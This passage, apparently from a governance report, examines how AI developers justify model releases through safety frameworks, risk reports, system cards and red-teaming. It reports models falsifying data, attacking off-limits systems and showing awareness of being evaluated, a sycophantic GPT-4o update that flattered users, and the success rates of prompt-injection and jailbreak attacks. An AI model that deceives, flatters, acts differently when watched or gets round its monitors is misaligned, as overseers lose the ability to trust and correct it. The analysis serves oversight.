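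The board and the Trust have to approve a Risk Report themselves only when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to that from models others already offer. The imaginary company that released its model because two rivals gave the same chemical advice was arguing from marginal risk. Under Anthropic's policy, a company that argued this way while the risk from the whole industry was high would also have to publish what it knew about rivals' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its judgement, what benefits it expected, and what it had done to warn the public and press for regulation. The chemist would then have a factual claim about the rival models to test. But Anthropic itself decides how large a role marginal risk played.

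OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

#### Redaction and outside review

Anthropic may cut material from the public version of a Risk Report to obey the law, protect trade secrets, keep dangerous information from spreading or preserve someone's privacy, and it may do so for other reasons too. Since version 3.4 of its framework, it must acknowledge each cut, and it aims to give a short reason, though often a very general one.

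Outside review of a report is compulsory only if two conditions are both met. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research. The public version must also be "significantly redacted", so that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can decide that a report meets the second condition. A heavily redacted report on a model that could help make a biological weapon would therefore need no outside review unless Anthropic concluded that the model had crossed the automated research threshold. The main protection against this is the Trust, which has been able to demand a review of any report since April 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, called the conditions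 for compulsory review a very high bar.

Once a review takes place, its terms are fairly good. The reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary cuts. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. They assess the reasoning, say where they disagree and judge whether the cuts to the public version were justified. They must keep confidential information private but may otherwise criticise the report and Anthropic's conduct. In practice, the confidentiality rules can remove important evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative.

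The timing weakens outside review as a check on the decision. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it. Anthropic intends to work towards having the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, but has not committed to this.

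Roughly once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could check whether the required officers signed a Risk Report on time, but would not judge whether they should have signed it. The policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing the result.

#### Logging people as well as models

One of Anthropic's plans comes unusually close to scrutinising people and AI systems in the same way. When Anthropic reaches the automated-research threshold, it intends to achieve what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. It would collect logs of all critical AI development work in one place and have AI search them for security threats, training that departs from Claude's published constitution, and worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves".

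Such logs could settle questions that now depend on memory, such as who changed a training process and when. They would record what people did to the models, but not why executives approved a release. Anthropic would keep the logs and publish noteworthy findings in its Risk Reports. The policy also does not specify who would act on a warning about the chief executive.

Anthropic also publishes further plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on and does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of old goals. A goal set in February 2026 was to find ways around its own biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such workarounds. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October, three months early, after comparing its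 automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Readers can check that the company did not quietly lower the target, but they have to rely on Anthropic for the comparison.

### The retreat from a unilateral pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to stop, whatever its rivals were doing. Version 3.0 removed that obligation in February 2026.

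Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If a careful company stops and the others carry on, the least careful ones determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic accepts that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to plan for.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Anthropic judges the evidence itself, and it admits that it will often know too little to tell whether either situation applies. Neither promise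 would apply in a close race between several companies with uneven safeguards, which is roughly how things stand now.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic after pushing for it for about a year, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and said Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He argued that some of the old requirements were distorting its safety work. Karnofsky is right about what the earlier versions allowed, but his defence also shows how little outsiders could rely on the old promise, since it was most likely to lapse in a race with less careful rivals, when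 they would have needed it most.

GovAI thought the Risk Reports and the Roadmap would make Anthropic more transparent, although both still depend largely on the company's account of itself. It preferred that a company be honest about its constraints rather than make commitments it would not keep. It worried most that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

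The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more critical. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he read the company's October share prospectus as playing down both the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He concluded that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators in its offices but would not slow down unless the industry did so together. He was judging the company more than the wording of version 3.0, but Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices matters a great deal when a policy lets it decide whether to pause.

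A month later Anthropic did hold back on its own. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Version 3.1 of its policy had already made clear that it could pause whenever it saw fit. The pause is some evidence against Mowshowitz's reading. But because the pause was discretionary, the policy contains no test for when it should end. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Anthropic lifts it because the problem is solved or because waiting has become expensive.

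### Scores for the texts, and separate texts for the law

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to about 35%. SaferAI calculated that a company adopting the best practices from all twelve frameworks would score only a little over half the available marks. Most developers could therefore improve greatly by copying one another, but on many criteria even the best framework scored poorly. SaferAI also found that companies generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate.

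The study predates the 2026 versions of the frameworks, so its scores do not cover Anthropic's Risk Reports or the end of Anthropic's unilateral promise. They also do not measure whether a company follows its framework. A framework with a firm promise to stop would probably score better than one without it, even if the company had no intention of keeping the promise. GovAI had this situation in mind when it preferred honesty. The scores are more useful for finding what a framework leaves out, since an outsider can hardly accuse a company of breaking a limit it never set.

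Anthropic and OpenAI have written documents to meet laws such as California's, separate from their voluntary safety policies. Anthropic's is called the Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI's the Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic explains in its voluntary policy that it wants to keep the policy focused on the measures it considers most important, and that it deals with other legal duties elsewhere. A company can also experiment more freely with a voluntary policy if changing the policy does not alter the company's legal position.

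The same words can mean different things in different documents. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense in its voluntary policy and leaves statutory definitions to its compliance documents. California's SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of casualties. Anthropic's compliance framework also covers cyberattacks, for which its voluntary policy has no threshold. Anyone who wants to hold a company to a commitment therefore has to find out which document contains it, and a regulator may not be able to enforce the better-known document.

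### The frameworks and the five questions

Companies mostly state their rules beforehand, but they can change them at short notice. Anthropic can publish a new version of its policy as late as the day it takes effect, and it revised version 3.0 four times in under five months. Two of those revisions changed the threshold for automated research. The July one settled a disputed case by specifying that the threshold is not met if AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress level. Anthropic sensibly explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and has been hard to define. But the change took effect on July 8, a week before the date as of which Anthropic's August Risk Report assessed its models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those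 models had crossed the threshold anyway.

Anthropic (2026) lists earlier examples on its page of policy updates. It disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late in the policy's first year, and it then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, eight days before releasing its first model under one of its security standards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the standard had to withstand. The change log is least helpful on the largest change, version 3.0. The entry only calls it a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation, and in May 2026 the page offered no marked-up comparison with the previous version.

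OpenAI changes its framework less often, so some of its rules are out of date. When it paused its largest training run in August 2026, it wanted more evidence that the model was aligned and said it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. An outsider could not have predicted that decision from the published thresholds.

Developers show only part of the evidence behind their determinations. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic determined that it had met the automated-research threshold and announced this in an amended share prospectus. It based the determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing did not identify the future models or give the size of the expected acceleration, and some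 of Anthropic's forecasts remain unpublished. It is reasonable to let a company act on forecasts, since by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. But this leaves outsiders unable to check the determination against results.

The frameworks' strongest commitments, at least on paper, are to giving reasons. Both companies undertake to publish their reasoning, and Anthropic must also weigh risks against benefits. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report rests on eight numbered claims, for example that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, so a critic can identify a claim that fails and show what depends on it. But a report written every few months may explain the company's general view of risk without explaining why it released a particular model when it did.

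**Is the decider named?** Both companies identify the final decision-maker by job title, and Anthropic also names the bodies that must approve a marginal-risk argument. The independence of those bodies is less clear. Anthropic's chief executive sits on its board. The Trust elects most of the directors, but under the share structure in the prospectus, the founders will control 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement lets the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, which he describes as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

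Neither framework gives members of the public a right to an answer if they challenge a decision. Anthropic's employees are better placed, since at least 200 of them see the full Risk Report and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, which obliges the company to investigate and to update the board every quarter. An outside reviewer can publish a disagreement, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to respond to it or to delay anything.

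It is unclear whether the November determination makes outside review compulsory. That rule applies to a model that has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic's determination was about expected progress, and one day earlier it had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have crossed. The policy separately promises outside review of the company's progress on its plans for automated research, without the condition about redaction, so reviewers may well be involved anyway. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements, but the plan does not mention a power to stop a release.

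## What model cards and system cards reveal about release decisions

Outsiders can learn from a safety framework how a developer intends to make decisions, but they mostly have to rely on the system card to find out what the developer decided about a particular model and why.

Model cards and system cards can explain why a developer released a model, but current ones are almost entirely about how the model performed in tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra contains more than fifty figures and about twenty tables on that model, and only one sentence on who judged its safeguards good enough for a public launch. If a model scores 63% on a virology exam, a reader still needs to know what score would have delayed the release and what the developer concluded from 63%.

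In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi examines whether an outside reader of cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can follow the steps from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the card may still be candid and useful, but it gives the reader only a summary of the company's judgement.

### Scoring what developers disclose

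The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have published since 2023, covers the widest range of disclosures. The December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators. The indicators cover the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and how people use it. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

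A company earns a point for disclosing something, whether or not it has done that thing well. The scoring notes in the *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), give examples. Anthropic earned a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. It missed one on data processing because it described its methods as "including" two techniques, which left open whether there were others. A company can earn the point on pay and protection for the people who produce training data by disclosing that it does not know how they are paid and protected.

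The index is of little help on release decisions. The 2023 and 2024 editions had an indicator for how a developer makes them, but the 2025 edition does not. Its closest indicators measure whether a company discloses its risk thresholds and the stages of a model's release. A company could earn both points without explaining why it released a model.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024, and Meta's dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The researchers had made several of the indicators harder since 2024, which may explain part of the fall. But some companies did become less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

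*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It covers only the quality of the report, not whether the tests were good or the conclusions right. A report can earn full, partial or no credit on each criterion. A developer that leaves out dangerous details can still earn credit if an independent party has seen them and publicly vouches for them, which is a modest form of confidential review.

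Some of STREAM's criteria come close to calling for a decision record. To meet them, a developer must connect its overall conclusion to the evidence and describe results that would have led to a different conclusion. It must also report how long people had to interpret the results before deployment, and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which came out before the standard. For most of the tests, two analysts graded the reporting separately, and all three authors settled disagreements. They also sent their judgements to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report, and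 seven were met by none. None of the companies gave a sample question, a full account of how testers tried to get the best performance out of the model, or a concrete description of the results that would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, but did not explain what combination of results would have changed its view of the risk.

Gaps in a report can also make a model look less capable than it is. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results only with those of its own other models, which it somewhat outperformed. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress, but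 it had used an easier format in which the model picks a single right answer. When the test's makers required the models to find every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

OpenAI has since improved on this. In the Astra card, it used the harder format, reported that human experts had averaged 22%, and gave 31% as the score that would indicate a High rating. Astra scored 56%, or 63% if its refusals count as correct answers.

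The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their conduct as well as their disclosure. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence gathered up to June 3. Each expert chose how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades. The institute publishes the evidence but keeps the individual grades confidential, so a company can't tell which experts gave it low grades.

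| Company | Transparency score, Wan and colleagues, 2025 | STREAM criteria met at least in part, Reed and colleagues, 2025 | Grades from the Future of Life Institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Middle group | At most 11 of 23 on any test | C+ overall, C+ for risk assessment |
| OpenAI | Middle group | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | C overall, C+ for risk assessment |
| Google DeepMind | Middle group (as Google) | At most 5 of 19 on any test | C overall, C+ for risk assessment |
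| Meta | Middle group (31) | Not scored | D+ overall, D+ for risk assessment |
| DeepSeek | Middle group | Not scored | F overall, F for risk assessment |
| xAI | Joint lowest (14) | Not scored | F overall, D- for risk assessment |
| IBM | Highest (95) | Not scored | Not graded |

The scores conflict most sharply over DeepSeek. Wan and colleagues' Transparency Index places it in the same group as Anthropic and OpenAI, but the Future of Life Institute gives it a failing grade, partly because it has published no safety framework. The index awards points on many topics that have little to do with severe risk, such as water use and terms of service. It also gives a point for releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which DeepSeek does. IBM's score of 95 is likewise weak evidence of how it would handle a dangerous model.

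Whether Anthropic or OpenAI ranks higher also depends on the questions asked. According to Wan and colleagues, Anthropic discloses almost everything that OpenAI does, and more. The Future of Life Institute's panel put OpenAI slightly ahead on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with more varied outside testers, so a company can evidently test more than a competitor while disclosing less. Google DeepMind matched both on risk assessment in 2026, although its report had done worst under STREAM a year earlier. The change may reflect real improvement or just the different questions. None of these scores measures how well a company explained a particular release, which has to be judged from the record of that release.

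### The GPT-6 Astra record

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity. The company published a good deal about it over four weeks, so Astra's release is a fair test of how much an outsider can learn from a relatively full record.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, repeats the framework's rule that a model is Critical if it can exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. The rule also covers models that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" this level of ability. It cited internal tests from the previous few days and the views of experts, but gave no scores. The lack of scores is reasonable in a warning issued within a day, since waiting for a full report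 would have made the warning less useful.

OpenAI held back work on Astra in several ways that summer, for reasons that are easy to confuse. The two-week stop in training, which also affected Astra, gave OpenAI time to secure its systems after July's Hugging Face incident. On August 7 it announced a pause on any internal activity with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also delayed some larger training runs for future versions of Astra until it had set higher standards for the environment they would run in.

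On September 1, OpenAI disclosed in its *Path to Astra* post that it had restarted the large run four days earlier, on August 28, once the new requirements were in place. It had described measures such as isolated networks, wider monitoring and stricter alignment thresholds, but not the level the run had to reach, so outsiders still don't know exactly what condition OpenAI had set for itself.

#### From evidence to rating

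The September 1 post also confirmed the Critical rating and gave the first detailed evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a web browser's JavaScript engine into attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws had appeared in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and also used two previously unknown flaws.

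The system card, published on September 3, describes the most important evidence, the attacks on real software, more exactly. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and some standard tools but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the finished product's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. The September 1 post had described the browser attack without mentioning the weaker copy. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

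Readers can follow most of OpenAI's reasoning from this evidence to the rating. They have to trust OpenAI's account of how well defended the targets were, because it withheld the products' names while their makers fixed the flaws. They also have to trust its judgement that these results satisfy a rule about "many" systems. One outside tester saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and OpenAI does not explain how it weighed that against its own results. But a Critical rating obliges the company to take more care, so if OpenAI was wrong to apply it, the mistake probably burdened the company more than the public.

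#### From safeguards to release

The judgement that the safeguards were sufficient is harder to check, and a mistake there would put the public at risk. In the September 1 post, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release", but also said that a new wave of red-teaming was still under way. Two days later, it reported in the card that its searches had found more jailbreaks and that it had added protections against them. The card gives no dates for these discoveries, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient before or after making them.

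OpenAI describes the safeguards at length. When tested with attempts to jailbreak it for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors check Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause a task, but because they run while it works, they may act too late. Only approved users get help with more sensitive security work. OpenAI considered three catastrophes: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of international financial systems that costs billions. It did not publish an estimate of how likely any of these would be with the safeguards on, or a minimum result the safeguards had to achieve.

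OpenAI may have a fuller argument that it has not published. The safeguards section of the card is a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, and OpenAI removed some material from it, including details that could help attackers. According to the card's only sentence on who decided, the Safety Advisory Group drew on the internal report for its recommendation, and "OpenAI leadership" drew on it in judging the safeguards good enough to launch Astra publicly. Under the company's framework, "leadership" should mean the chief executive or someone the chief executive appointed. Readers cannot tell from the card which of them decided, whether anyone in the advisory group disagreed, or what an independent reader would have thought of the full report.

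OpenAI gives one explicit argument for releasing Astra despite the decline in monitorability. It is confident in the release because Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety and security restrictions in the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model keeps to its instructions and limits. This partly explains why OpenAI found the decline acceptable.

Outsiders can test this argument, and it has weaknesses. Doing better than GPT-5.6 Sol is a low standard, since that model attacked off-limits systems in 55% of the runs in one test without the usual safeguards. Astra attacked none, which is much better evidence than the comparison. But the value of any such test depends on whether the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. In a simulation of ordinary coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with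 2.8% for its predecessor. When OpenAI excluded every case where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations. This check is sensible, but it catches only the awareness that a model puts into words, and Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than its predecessor did.

OpenAI also changed the card after the release. Its change log lists corrected health scores, the removal of a chart that OpenAI thought confusing, and the clarifications of September 9. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a post from launch day, has almost the same opening summary as the card and makes the same claim that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. But the card now has a sentence, missing from the post, that directs readers to the limitations caused by evaluation awareness. OpenAI probably added that sentence with the other clarifications, six days after people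 started using the model.

### Late and missing cards

Two releases in 2025 came without even a basic card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March as an experimental model and published a short card about three weeks later. The more detailed report that Reed and colleagues scored is dated June 27, about three months after the public began using the model. Calling a model experimental makes little difference to someone who wants to misuse it. xAI launched Grok 4 in July without a card and published one in late August.

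A late card can still be useful to researchers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compares the testing of both models and six others. But a card published after release can't help anyone who might have objected beforehand, and the developer writes it knowing how the launch went.

Google DeepMind now publishes more. For Gemini 3 Pro, it produced a model card and a separate report under its safety framework. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with extending that framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models. The institute is more critical of xAI, which fell from fourth place to seventh between the winter and summer editions of the institute's index. xAI published no data on whether its models can carry out AI research, and the institute found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's thresholds to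 a deployment decision. Without such a procedure, even a prompt and complete model card would not show readers what a bad result had led to.

Competition for good scores probably won't fix this. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all landed in the middle of the ranking by Wan and colleagues, who suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than the rest, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

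### The cards and the five questions

The Critical rule for cybersecurity was public long before Astra, so OpenAI could not have shaped it to fit the results. Its other thresholds are harder to judge. The Astra card introduced three new biology tests and published their thresholds alongside Astra's scores, which all fell short of the Critical level. OpenAI had consulted 14 outside experts and admitted that these thresholds were difficult to set, but readers can't confirm that it fixed them before it saw the results. OpenAI also promises not to accept further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it doesn't say what the limit is.

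Cards are most informative about what a model can do. The best cards include failed tests, comparisons with human experts and doubts about the benchmarks. Cards contain much less evidence about whether the safeguards are strong enough, partly for good security reasons. STREAM's remedy would work here too. An independent party could read the full Safeguards Report and state publicly whether the summary is fair.

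OpenAI gives fuller reasons for Astra's rating than for its release. In its framework, OpenAI promised to publish "our reasoning for the deployment decision", a phrase McCaslin and colleagues quote, but the Astra card only partly fulfils that promise. By contrast, OpenAI clearly explains that it did not test the smaller GPT-6 Luna for Critical biological ability because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High level. Knowing the basis for that decision, a critic could dispute the rule or check the scores.

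Naming "leadership" as the decision-maker is vaguer than the description of who decides in OpenAI's own framework. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. If they overrode the group on a launch, a sentence like the one in the Astra card might not reveal that. The institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a deployment independently of the executives.

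Outsiders have had some success in changing what companies disclose. When the Transparency Index team asked developers for reports in 2024, the companies disclosed new information on an average of about 17 indicators each. In 2025, however, six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and xAI, did not prepare a report, and the researchers had to gather the information themselves. Outsiders influence release decisions much less often. Someone who finds a new jailbreak in Astra can send it to OpenAI, which has a team to investigate and fix such problems, but the company describes no comparable process for reporting flaws in its argument for releasing the model.

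## How red-team findings entered release decisions

Red-teaming before a launch gives people outside a company's leadership a chance to influence a release while the company can still delay or change the model. Their influence depends partly on what the company decides before they start: who the testers are, which version of the model they test, how long they have, which safeguards are on and what they may publish. The company usually also decides whether a problem they found counts as fixed. Any of these decisions can make a worrying result look reassuring, so an outsider needs to know about them as well as the result.

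### Arrangements that shape the result

Testers mostly find the problems they know how to look for. OpenAI's outside testers for GPT-6 Astra included AISI, Apollo Research, which studies deception and sabotage by AI models, and Gray Swan, which develops automated attacks on them. The group is well qualified to find those dangers, but nobody would expect it to notice bad medical advice. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so the developer also controls who takes part. If a company names its testers and states who chose them, who paid them and what it asked them to examine, critics can point out important expertise that was missing.

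Developers often keep training a model while testers test it. Apollo received what OpenAI describes as a near-final, representative version of Astra. To judge how representative it was, a reader would need to know which version Apollo tested, which one OpenAI released and what changed between them.

Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read the model's chain of thought on only two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in about half of the samples. Because of this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. To its credit, OpenAI included this caveat in its system card, since a reader who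 saw only the two rates would have drawn a much more favourable conclusion about Astra.

The computing power available to testers matters, as does the number of days they have. AISI found that raising the usual limits on an AI agent's computing power changes how capable it appears. A useful record therefore states how much time, staff and computing power the testers had, and lists anything they wanted to try but couldn't. It should also explain any missing comparisons. For example, Apollo compared Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5, rather than GPT-5.6 Sol, because Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought.

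A test with the safeguards off measures what a model can do, while a test with them on is closer to what an ordinary user could get from it. Gray Swan tested how well a version of Astra with safeguards on resisted prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. It estimated that attackers given 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI often switches some filters off to see the model's full abilities. If a developer published only results with the safeguards on, readers would not know what could happen if those safeguards failed, so the record needs to include which protections were active in each test.

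Testing without safeguards also carries risks. The Mythos 5 incident described earlier came to light on July 28, 2026, when AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had been testing models with access to the open internet and with some safety filters disabled.

#### Publication rights and legal protection

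A tester's own report is usually more useful to outsiders than a developer's summary of it, because the tester decides what to emphasise. For example, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category. The available details on four other tests of OpenAI's Astra models show how much testers' access and the publication of results can vary.

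| Tester and subject | Version and safeguards | Time or scale | First publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra | Before release, cyber filters off | About 500 runs for each of two sets of instructions | Summary in OpenAI's card at launch; AISI's own report 25 days later |
| Apollo, deception and sabotage by GPT-6 Astra | Near-final version | Three days, two with readable reasoning | Summary in OpenAI's card at launch |
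| Gray Swan, prompt injection against GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards on | 1,810 selected attacks | Results in OpenAI's card at launch |
| AISI, network attacks by GPT-6.2 Astra | Before release, cyber safeguards off | Four days | AISI's own report two weeks after launch |

These dates don't show what the testers had the right to publish. An organisation that waits 25 days may have agreed to a delay or needed the time to finish writing. Outsiders can object to the terms only if the record states whether the tester needed the developer's approval, how long it had to wait and whether the developer removed anything.

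People who test a model without an invitation can choose what to test and when to publish, but they take more risk. A company may treat a good-faith attempt to get around its safeguards as a breach of its terms of use, and close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. Bug bounties remove much of this risk for the kinds of testing they cover, though the company still sets the terms. A broader written promise not to punish good-faith testing would protect researchers who study problems the company hadn't considered. The record should include any such promise and its exceptions, since a researcher who fears losing access may keep quiet about a serious flaw.

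#### Deciding that a problem is fixed

In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users. CAISI's demonstration attack got past the protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of a company announcement.

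Here the finding led directly to action. But a company can call a flaw fixed when the original attack stops working, even if a slightly different one would still succeed. To challenge such a claim, an outsider needs to know how serious the flaw was, when the tester reported it, who tested the repaired version and how often attacks still worked. It is better for the original tester to test the repair. AISI could not properly test the fix for its GPT-5.5 jailbreak, so the only evidence for that fix came from OpenAI.

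### The GPT-4o update that testers doubted

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, explains in unusual detail how this happened.

Before OpenAI launches a new model, experienced staff spend time with it in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers thought the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions alone, but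 decided to launch it because of the users' reactions.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the model's behavior was clearly a problem, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version. It later described the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

The public knew very little about the update at the time. OpenAI expected it to be subtle, so it did not announce it prominently, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. The week it withdrew the update, OpenAI published a first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it promised changes to training and stronger guardrails. The longer account added the testers' doubts and OpenAI's reasons for overriding them.

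OpenAI also disclosed that none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec already discouraged it. The company had tests for hallucination and deception but had mostly used them to track progress, not to block releases. An outsider who had known in advance that the launch tests omitted sycophancy could have objected that OpenAI was not enforcing its own rule.

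Still, OpenAI wrote the account after it knew the result, which makes it weaker evidence. It doesn't say how many testers had doubts, quote their notes from before the launch, or name who made the decision. Readers can follow the reasoning as the company remembered it a week later, but can't check whether the testers' original warnings were stronger or vaguer than OpenAI describes.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the testers. That is a fair reading of this case, but it's hard to turn into a general rule. Suppose testers had felt uneasy about 20 updates and only this one had turned out badly. A policy of stopping whenever someone felt uneasy would then have blocked 19 updates that OpenAI was right to release. If half the updates had caused trouble, ignoring the testers would look reckless.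 Outsiders would need a record of all such warnings to tell which is closer to the truth.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as possible reasons to block a launch, even if user trials looked good. Outsiders can hold the company to this promise only if it records the launches it approved despite testers' doubts.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

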